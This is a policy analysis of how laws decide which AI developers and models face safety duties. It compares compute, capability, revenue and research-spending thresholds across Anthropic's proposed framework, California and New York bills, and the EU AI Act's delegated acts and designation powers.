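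On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. A waiting period would close part of this gap by giving evaluators time before the riskiest internal uses, but it starts after training, so it can't protect the parameters during the run. To protect them then, the law needs a trigger that the developer can work out before training starts. Training compute is one such trigger, and another would be a presumption that a developer's next large model has any dangerous ability that its last one had.

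A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it becomes saturated when most models score close to the maximum. Ho and colleagues found that a typical test is useful for only a year or two. Suppose a law covers models that score above 50 per cent on a test of laboratory knowledge. The best model scores 20 per cent when the law passes, and three years later even small models score 90. Regulators couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the dangerous ability had spread, in which case the law should cover all these models, or whether the questions were much easier than the laboratory work they were supposed to represent.

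The regulator would then have to write harder tasks, and doing so changes which models the law covers just as much as editing a compute figure does. A capability trigger therefore needs its own updating procedure. The regulator must also choose whether to publish the tasks. Developers can train on published tasks, intentionally or not, but if the tasks are secret, developers can't use them to work out in advance whether the law will apply.

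Near the threshold, chance makes the results of a short test unreliable. If the threshold is 50 per cent, a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent will still reach it in about 18 per cent of 100-task tests. With 1,000 tasks of the same kind, it would do so in about one test in a thousand. Generating 1,000 realistic tasks is feasible for hacking but would be very expensive for work with pathogens, so a biological trigger would probably have to rely partly on expert judgement.

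Without some other filter, a capability trigger requires every developer to test every model, even those that nobody has reason to suspect of having the capability. LawAI calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement. Heim and Koessler support the same two-step design.

### The case for dropping compute

Sara Hooker led Cohere's research arm when she published her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere draws on the essay in its policy primer and disputes both links in the argument for thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

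The first link is weak because developers can improve a model in many ways with little extra training compute. They can remove duplicates and poor material from the data, fine-tune the model on instructions, or connect it to tools and documents. New designs can matter even more. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a system to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The second link is weak because risk also depends on the training data, on safety work and on where people use the model. A compute threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it instead of making their models safer.

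Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with thresholds that work well in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine, where it says the measure is directly related to harm. But the example arguably supports using compute as a first filter for AI models. Doctors use birth weight to decide which babies to check more closely, even though many small babies are healthy and some heavier ones are ill.

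Cohere's main evidence is that small models often beat larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for instance, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, and a model with 22 times fewer parameters uses the same compute if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. The comparison therefore shows that size is a poor guide to ability, but doesn't show the same for training compute. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, since two of its other examples of successful small models are its own. The DeepSeek models described earlier are better evidence for Hooker's view, because outsiders have estimated their training compute.

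The primer also argued in July 2024 that no existing models were likely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present risks. But by Epoch AI's estimates, a handful of models were already above the EU's threshold then.

Van der Geest objects more broadly that a lot of harm comes from systems that use very little compute. The Dutch tax agency used a simple risk-profiling algorithm to look for benefit fraud, and it wrongly flagged families based on attributes such as dual nationality and income. The results included unjust debt collection and the separation of families. No compute threshold could have covered that system, but rules on how public agencies use software would help. This is a good argument against treating a compute threshold as a complete AI law, but a legislature can't use it to identify the general-purpose models that could help with a biological attack.

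Neither critic recommends giving up compute entirely. Cohere suggests alternative or complementary criteria, thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting compute. Van der Geest would keep compute as one input among many. Their evidence supports no longer using compute as the only trigger. Dropping it completely would leave the law without a measure that developers know before training, and neither critic offers another such measure.

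### Anthropic's proposal

The most prominent current proposal lowers the number and adds conditions about money. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, recommends that US federal duties apply to a developer that meets both of these criteria:

- It develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

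These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage an outside evaluator. A rival federal draft, the Great American AI Act, uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested different amounts, for example about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The newer revenue condition is five times as high, so it exempts more companies.

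The framework also uses capability to decide when covered developers must publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and tests. A developer must publish one when it releases a covered model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of four risk areas, or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic expects it may make sense to add a capability threshold for coverage itself, because "the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall".

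### Who could change Anthropic's number

A government agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year under the framework, with input from industry, academics and civil society. The framework doesn't specify whether the agency could then change the 10^25 figure or only recommend a change. It notes that agency rulemaking could help keep "implementation guidance" current, but calls for safeguards against too much discretion. Such guidance would cover how developers carry out their duties, which is a separate matter from deciding which developers have them.

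Anthropic then turned its ideas into a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill "remarkably rigid". The Commerce Department would be in charge but could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, leaving Congress as the only route to stronger rules.

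Hashim does not discuss the compute figure specifically. If it is as rigid as the rest of the bill he describes, only a new Act of Congress could change it, and states could no longer try their own numbers. That would be a serious weakness in a threshold that may need to fall sixfold in a year. LawAI advises naming a capable body to update the threshold and giving it the necessary information and expertise. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, similarly told Hashim that if Congress overrides state laws, it should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

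These terms may change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also wrote that it was probably time to re-evaluate "thresholds", meaning the level of damage at which a court could block a model (over $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries). In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic does not offer to change the compute threshold or who could amend it.

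### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the 10^25 threshold on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) paraphrases him as arguing that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of the leading models, so it could cover developers of much less capable systems. Small firms and independent developers would then, he argued, bear costs that richer laboratories can absorb more easily.

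The two sides have been arguing about this for over a year. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules to hold back its competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a September 2026 post, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop pretending that they needed evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post.

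The revenue and research-spending conditions answer Sacks's objection for most of the firms he had in mind. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations costs about $14 million by Heim and Koessler's low estimate. A company that spent that much would be covered only if it also earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. An independent developer or an ordinary start-up would have no duties under the framework, however much compute it used to train its models. EconoTimes doesn't mention the revenue and spending conditions in its account of the dispute.

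Because of these conditions, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 can't add any developer that is below both money limits. It adds large companies whose biggest models fall between the two figures, and more models from large companies that were already covered. Anthropic would probably have more models covered, if McCandlish's statement is right. Lowering the compute threshold itself would therefore be an odd way to pursue regulatory capture.

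Part of the objection still holds, however. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million but 0.02 per cent from one earning $50 billion. Companies just above the money limits would be at a real disadvantage, and some of them will be far behind the leaders. Smaller firms, including start-ups, could also face costs if their clients insist on similar tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises businesses that buy advanced AI tools to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their vendors now, because these are likely to shape future contracts.

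Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is weaker than it looks. Outsiders' estimates of the training compute of the largest recent models are speculative, and, as GPT-5 showed, training compute is a poor measure of how far behind a company is. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could use a twentieth of the compute of the largest run and still lead the field.

The money conditions exempt small developers even when their models are dangerous. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post about a federal draft with a 10^26 threshold, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with over $3 billion in funding. According to the post, it could easily have trained a model above the threshold without having to tell anyone. Anthropic's alternative condition on research spending narrows this gap, but a laboratory that spread $3 billion over four years would spend $750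 million a year and remain exempt.

### Four models under each option

The options are easier to compare on specific cases. Suppose that four companies each train one model:

- A large company trains a weak model with 3 × 10^26 operations, using poor methods.
- Another large company trains one of the world's leading models with 5 × 10^25.
- A start-up distils a model with a total of 3 × 10^24.
- A small firm trains an ordinary model with 2 × 10^25.

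This example assumes that, of the four models, only the leading model and the distilled model can help with a serious cyberattack, so an ideal law would cover only those two. The start-up and the small firm are below both of Anthropic's financial limits, and the largest training run so far took 10^27 operations.

| Trigger | Weak model, 3 × 10^26 | Leading model, 5 × 10^25 | Distilled model, 3 × 10^24 | Small firm's model, 2 × 10^25 | Errors |
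|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Includes the weak model; misses the leading and distilled models |
| Lower to 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Includes the weak and small firm's models; misses the distilled model |
| Lower to 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Includes the weak and small firm's models |
| Raise to 10^27 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Misses the leading and distilled models |
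| 10 per cent of the largest run | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Same as keeping 10^26, for now |
| Performance close to the best models | Not covered | Covered | Only if it scores near the top | Not covered | May miss the distilled model |
| Anthropic's 10^25 with money conditions | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Includes the weak model; misses the distilled model |
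| Capability test for every model | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | None if the test is accurate, but duties start late and everyone must test |
| Test only models above 10^24 | Tested, then released | Covered | Covered | Tested, then released | Two harmless models bear the cost of testing |
| No compute trigger, rules on uses only | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | Misses dangerous abilities outside the regulated uses |

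Raising the threshold to 10^27 would miss two dangerous models, while lowering it to 10^24 would require testing two harmless ones. By the first-filter argument, missing the dangerous models is worse, so the lower threshold is clearly better for a law about catastrophic harm, as long as developers can be exempted from the heavier duties by showing that a model is harmless.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the treatment of the distilled model depends on who makes it. A covered developer that released it would have to include it in the risk report the framework requires every six months, which covers all the models the developer serves to outsiders. If a start-up made the same model, none of the framework's requirements would apply. The small firm's harmless model and the start-up's dangerous one are both exempt because neither company meets the financial conditions, so changing the compute figure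 can't separate them.

Testing every model trained with more than 10^24 operations does separate them, and it looks like the best of these options if the government pays for small developers' tests or runs them itself. But this threshold would still become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then after about seven months a developer could match the distilled model's abilities with less than 10^24 operations.

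## Setting the line in money

A legislature can also use what developers spend or earn to decide which of them have duties. Lawmakers have used or proposed three tests: the cost of one training run, the developer's yearly revenue, and its yearly spending on research and development. They chose these tests mainly to spare small firms, but a threshold in dollars also works like a compute threshold that rises without amendment, because a fixed sum buys more computation as chips get cheaper.

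### Two bills that priced the training run

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. Developers would have made a reasonable assessment of the cost themselves, using "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The bill would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

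SB 1047 originally had no price condition. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced in 2024 that one would be added in response to critics, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Some later summaries misstate the final rule. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a model as covered if it exceeded either the compute figure or the price, but the final text required it to exceed both.

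From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two compute figures every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The original figures would have stayed in force until the first reset. The agency would have had no power over the dollar amounts, as Inside Global Tech points out. These amounts would have risen each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100.

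Under this division of powers, the agency might have been unable to extend the law to more models. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26, so the dollar condition was already stricter than the compute condition. Lowering the compute figure, even to 10^24, would not have covered a single extra model. Raising it above 1.4 × 10^26 would have changed the law's scope, but only by exempting models. Their price is a low estimate, so in practice the agency might at first have been able to cover more models by lowering the figure, but falling prices would have ended that. The same would have happened to the fine-tuning rule. At their price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million, but if chips improve by 49 per cent a year, that falls below $10 million within two years.

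Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it focused on "the most expensive and large-scale models", when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The price condition made that problem worse.

New York's RAISE bill, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also set a threshold of more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Under the New York State Senate's text, developers had to use average published prices for cloud compute in the United States, which an outsider could have looked up too. The bill did not adjust the dollar figure for inflation. A company that bought full rights to a frontier model would also have taken on the large developer's duties.

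### What $100 million buys

If the number of operations a dollar buys grows h-fold each year and algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold, then after t years a fixed sum buys h^t times as many operations and (h × g)^t times as much effective compute.

Epoch AI estimates h at 1.49, or growth of 49 per cent a year, for 2023 to 2025. It divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter, across 24 kinds of chip, by the amount buyers spent on them. The table starts from Heim and Koessler's price and applies this rate and an efficiency gain of 3× a year.

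| Years after the law | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective compute, compared with year 0 | Cost of matching the original $100 million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1× | $100 million |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.5× | $22 million |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 20× | $5 million |
| 3 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 89× | $1.1 million |

After three years, $100 million buys 3.3 times as many operations and 89 times as much effective compute. A developer could then spend just under the threshold and train a model far more capable than any the legislature meant to exempt.

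Epoch AI's 49 per cent rate is in constant 2025 dollars, so the table describes a threshold that rises with inflation, as SB 1047's would have. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45 per cent. If the threshold stays at $100 million, like New York's, that sum would buy 3.0 times as many operations after three years and 82 times as much effective compute. Adjusting the threshold for inflation therefore lets developers use about 8 or 9 per cent more computation after three years before the law applies, which is small compared with those increases.

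The hardware rate is also uncertain. Its 90 per cent range is 36 to 66 per cent a year, which gives 2.5 to 4.6 times the operations per dollar after three years. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), would give only 2.2 times. Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly, barely rising until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But the efficiency rate matters much more. If it is 6× a year instead of 3×, the 89 in the table becomes about 715.

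Epoch AI's rate also doesn't fit the two bills exactly, because it uses the purchase price of chips and the bills used rental prices. A shortage of cloud capacity can raise rents even while chips keep improving. And Epoch AI gives less weight to operations on less precise numbers, whereas SB 1047 counted every operation equally. If developers also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over the three years, $100 million could buy about 6.6 times as many operations.

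This drift helps a law meant to cover only the leading developers. If the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, they will be 69 times larger after three years. A fixed compute threshold would fall behind them by the same factor, but a fixed cost threshold would fall behind only 21-fold, so it would take longer to reach smaller firms. A cost threshold is worse than a compute threshold for a law aimed at a fixed level of harm, because the effective compute available to developers just below it would grow 89-fold over the three years, compared with 27-fold for a fixed compute threshold.

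### Working out the cost of a run

The price of a training run depends on what the developer pays for chips and whether it rents or owns them. Suppose a run uses 50 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, enough for about 10^26 operations if the chips run at 60 per cent of their rated speed. Renting the chips would cost $90 million at $1.80 an hour each, or $120 million at $2.40. If the developer owns the chips, the cost may be much lower. Epoch AI uses a 2025 purchase price of $26,000 for an H100. Spread over four years of constant use, that is 74 cents an hour, or $37 million for the run, not counting servers, buildings and electricity.

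Both bills used market prices, so they treated owned and rented chips alike. This was sensible, because a test based on actual costs would have made it easiest for the companies with the most hardware to stay below the threshold. In Epoch AI's data, one of Google's own chips delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners and avoids a chip seller's full margin. Under an actual-cost test, Google could have done far more training than a competitor before the law applied.

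Using market prices also creates problems. Neither bill specified whether a developer should use the price of the chip it trained on or an average across all chips. Fixing the price at the start of training lets a developer know in advance whether a run will cross the threshold, but two identical runs that start six months apart can fall on different sides of it. If chip rents rise by 20 per cent, a $90 million run would cost $108 million with no change to the model.

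New York's bill counted only the final training run, which left out failed experiments. It didn't specify how to count a run that breaks down partway and restarts from a saved copy. If the finished model took $95 million of computation and the developer had to repeat another $10 million of work, the counted cost could be either $95 million or $105 million. SB 1047 didn't address failed runs.

Both bills counted only the cost of computation, not staff, data or offices. Including salaries would bring the total closer to a model's full cost, but the developer would then have to divide each researcher's time between models. SB 1047 gave developers a reason to choose low estimates, because it capped fines at 10 per cent of the cost of the computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

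### Why the states moved to revenue

A company's revenue is already in its accounts, so a revenue test avoids most of these problems. California's next bill, SB 53, applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $100 million in annual revenue, according to a letter from BSA, a software trade group that opposed the bill. The legislature then raised the revenue figure to $500 million. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

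New York adopted the $500 million threshold to match California's. Its lawmakers had agreed to the change in January 2026, according to Mondaq, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the amendment replaced the old test based on compute spending. Illinois then used the same figure. The threshold thus came from a political compromise and a wish for uniform state laws. It helps identify which companies can afford the paperwork but doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

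The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the law should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted the expert group that Newsom had appointed after his veto, which called developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". The experts held this view because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek had shown, and because a size test might cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

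The second problem hardly arises under the state laws, because a company must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *More on SB 53* points out that California counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI, but a supermarket chain with $40 billion in sales still has no duties unless it trains a model that large.

The first problem is serious for well-funded laboratories with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. California requires the basic report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a low-revenue laboratory that keeps its models in-house does not have to publish that report or a safety framework. The revenue test is therefore weakest for laboratories without products, which are also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

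The test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earns $50 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not become a large developer until January 2029. For a company growing that fast, a year's delay could span a whole generation of models.

New York and California both add the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it, to the developer's own. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a separate subsidiary. But an investor that owns a large share of a laboratory without controlling it is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count.

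### The case for regulating developers

The third test is yearly research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and would also consider counting spending on compute alone.

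One reason they give is that a spending threshold could end legal arguments about what counts toward a model's compute total, which they expect to get harder. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with less compute than the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether the new model counts because a covered one helped to create it, and what to do if human researchers did half the work. If the test were the developer's total spending, regulators could determine who is covered without answering these questions.

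They also argue that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A developer might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, or combine a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology with a weaker model that does. Duties tied to individual models can miss all of these, and require the law to define when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer regulated as a company could instead report on all its models at regular intervals.

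Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with US financial regulation, which often supervises whole firms because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation focuses on the product because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI services are closer to banking in this respect because developers keep changing and running their models after release.

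This is a convincing case for duties that cover the whole company, but it doesn't settle which trigger to use. A law can apply such duties to any developer that trains one model with more than 10^26 operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider a sensible intermediate step. California's safety framework already partly does this, since it covers cybersecurity and internal governance as well as the models.

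The claim that a spending threshold needs fewer updates is only partly right. The list of leading companies does change more slowly than the list of leading models, and legislators can follow it more easily. But a fixed $1 billion, like a fixed $100 million, buys more effective compute each year. A developer that spends $900 million a year, all of it on computation, stays below the threshold even though the same budget buys about 89 times the effective compute after three years.

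Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they have no "very good answer" for the rest. Their proposal therefore suits a law for monitoring the most advanced work, but catching cheap, dangerous models would require another measure.

Anthropic's proposal accepts research spending as an alternative to revenue, which clearly works better than revenue alone for well-funded laboratories without products. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research is covered even if it sells nothing. Because the proposal also counts planned spending, the duties can begin before a large training run does.

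A spending test has accounting problems of its own. Failed runs and salaries count, but someone has to separate research spending from ordinary business spending. Suppose a company buys $4 billion of chips that last four years and uses them for research half the time. If it counts the research share when it pays, it spends $2 billion in the first year. If it spreads that share over the chips' lifetime, it spends $500 million a year. With a $1 billion threshold, the accounting method determines whether the law applies, so the statute has to specify which one to use. Companies might also split spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat such groups as one company, and there are so few large developers that the attempt would be easy to spot.

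| Test | When a developer knows the result | Main accounting dispute | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | Before training, if the law fixes the price date | Which market price to use and which runs to include | Efficient developers, even very large companies |
| Yearly revenue | After the previous year ends | Whose revenue to add | Laboratories without products |
| Yearly research spending | Before training, if planned spending counts | What counts as research and when to count chips | Efficient developers with small budgets |

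### What automatic indexing can track

All three tests need a way to keep the dollar figure current. US merger law has one of the best-known automatic formulas. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the federal government before completing mergers above a certain value, so that officials can decide which to investigate. Congress set the basic figure at $50 million in 2000 and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005, based on the change in gross national product. By 2025, it had reached $126.4 million, an average rise of about 4.5 per cent a year.

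The formula works well for its purpose. Congress doesn't have to vote on each increase, companies can predict the next figure fairly closely, and no company can influence the official statistics behind it. The increases are small enough that they surprise few businesses. Without them, ordinary economic growth would have pushed more and more minor deals over the threshold, leaving officials less time for important ones.

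But the formula depends only on the size of the economy, so it doesn't adjust when smaller mergers become more harmful. If a dominant company starts buying promising rivals for $90 million each, the threshold still rises the following year.

For an AI law aimed at a fixed danger, the same formula would move the threshold in the wrong direction. At 4.5 per cent a year, a $100 million training-cost threshold would rise to $114 million after three years, when by the arithmetic above it should have fallen to $1.1 million. SB 1047's inflation adjustment had the same flaw, and it rounded to the nearest $100, which is more precise than estimates of training cost can be.

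A legislature could instead lower the threshold in proportion to improvements in chips, so that $100 million would fall to about $30 million after three years, in constant dollars. That sum would buy the same 1.4 × 10^26 operations as $100 million did at the start, so the rule would again be a fixed compute threshold, but one that also requires a price estimate. To account for better methods as well, the formula would need an official figure for algorithmic efficiency, and no such figure is as widely accepted as the national accounts used in merger law.

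Indexing makes more sense for the revenue and spending thresholds that protect smaller companies, because what a company can afford depends on general prices. New York's definition doesn't adjust for them. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, and the heavier duties will reach companies that the legislature meant to spare. An inflation formula would fix that without a new law, but it wouldn't change the compute threshold.

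## The European Union: delegated acts and designation

The European Union can change the compute threshold in its AI Act without passing a new law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may amend the figure of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a measure that changes parts of a law under powers granted by that law. The Commission can also make decisions about individual models, either by accepting a provider's argument that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk or by designating a model below the threshold as posing such risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and almost two years later the figure was still 10^25.

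### A duty without a date

Article 51(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. The article sets no review date and, as Ansari points out, no formula for adjusting the number. Anyone who thinks the threshold is out of date would probably struggle to show that the Commission has broken the law by waiting.

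The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could justify changing the threshold, although the first would favor a lower threshold and the second a higher one. The words "state of the art" suggest that the threshold should follow the leading models, as does the comparative definition of high-impact capabilities in the European Commission's *Recital 111*. On that reading, better algorithms would justify a lower threshold only if the leading models needed less compute.

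The European Commission takes the same view in its published answers on general-purpose models, saying that an update would keep the threshold limited to the most advanced models. The Commission could also add other thresholds, such as one based on the number of users, which the recital allows. During the negotiations on the Act, a note from the Council of the EU (2023), which represents member states' governments, had already proposed one threshold for training compute and another for business users, and would have let the Commission specify technical details later. In the final Act, only compute triggers the presumption of systemic risk, and the number of users is one of the criteria for designation.

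Article 51(3) lets the Commission change which models it classifies as posing systemic risk, but not the duties attached to that classification. The Commission probably couldn't keep the threshold for the duty to notify at 10^25 FLOP and raise the threshold for the duty to reduce risks to 10^26. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to do that.

### From draft to effect

Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the procedure for adopting delegated acts. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by each member state. After adopting the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and an objection from either blocks the act. Neither institution can amend the act under the article, so they must accept or reject the Commission's threshold as it stands.

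The Act sets no time limit for drafting and consultation, so the total time is an estimate. The table assumes that the Commission already has its evidence and needs three to six months to draft the act, consult the national experts and adopt it.

| Step | Shorter case | Longer case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, consultation and adoption (assumed) | 3 months | 6 months |
| Time for Parliament or the Council to object | 3 months | 6 months |
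| Total | 6 months | 12 months |

The process could be quicker if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission early that they won't object. It would be much slower if the Commission wanted new research first. Its last group of outside experts began work in September 2024, and their studies came out in October 2025. Another round like that would bring the total to between 19 and 25 months.

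Thresholds go out of date fast enough that even a six-month delay matters. The compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.1-fold a year, so a threshold set at a certain fraction of that compute would be two to four times too low by the time it took effect, unless the Commission had allowed for the delay. A threshold meant to track a fixed ability would be 2.4 to 6 times too high if the compute needed for that ability fell sixfold a year.

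The Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 is easier to move because it stands in guidelines, which need no objection period.

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power by around the start of November 2028, nine months before the period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either institution can revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force stay valid.

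### Rebutting the presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can ask the Commission for an exception by sending arguments with its notification that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The provider carries the burden of proof. If the arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission must reject them and the model keeps its classification. The article sets no deadline for this decision.

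An inefficient model is the clearest case for rebutting the presumption that a model above the compute threshold matches the most advanced ones. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations but uses poor data, and the model ends up far behind the leaders on every test, those results are good evidence against the presumption.

But the company may have to submit its rebuttal before it has any test results for the model, since it normally has to notify the Commission around the start of pre-training. It can then offer only the planned design and results from smaller models trained the same way. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, suggests that companies notify in stages, with a first notice when they commit chips to the training run, more detail when training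 ends, and a final version when the model is finished. If the Commission allowed rebuttals at the second or third stage, it could judge them on the model's actual performance.

Article 52 lets a provider ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, but it doesn't expressly offer this for models classified automatically because they crossed the threshold. Such a model may have ranked among the leaders in 2024 and now be well behind them. Its provider had little basis for contesting the classification when it notified the Commission, because the model was new. Raising the threshold would remove such models from the classification all at once.

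Rebuttal was meant for only a few models. Under the article, it happens "exceptionally", and each case needs its own decision. It can correct for a threshold that covers a few harmless models, but it would work badly if most models above the threshold were harmless.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the threshold is meant to catch. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but didn't, for example because the provider undercounted its training compute.

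Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria. According to the recital, they include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The European Commission also lists evaluations of the model's capabilities. The Commission has to make an overall assessment rather than rely on a single score or number. A model of ordinary ability could qualify because very many businesses depend on it.

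These criteria can cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, because the Commission can judge a finished model by its test results.

Models below the compute threshold that have high-impact capabilities are hard to find. In principle, the provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations must still notify the Commission if the model has such capabilities, because the threshold only creates a presumption and Article 51 classifies any model with these capabilities as having systemic risk. But the provider would need to know which tests count and what scores matter, and the Act leaves the Commission to supply benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts. Without them, the Commission depends on its own monitoring and on alerts from the panel, which both work best once a model is on the market.

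The Act allows for some of this delay. The recital states that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release. A late designation still helps if customers use the model through the provider's servers, because the provider can add safeguards to the service. If the provider has published the parameters, others may already have copied them, and new duties on the provider won't recover those copies.

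Designation is faster than a delegated act because Parliament and the Council have no period in which to object. The Commission can act as soon as it has assembled the evidence. A provider that disagrees can request reassessment after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

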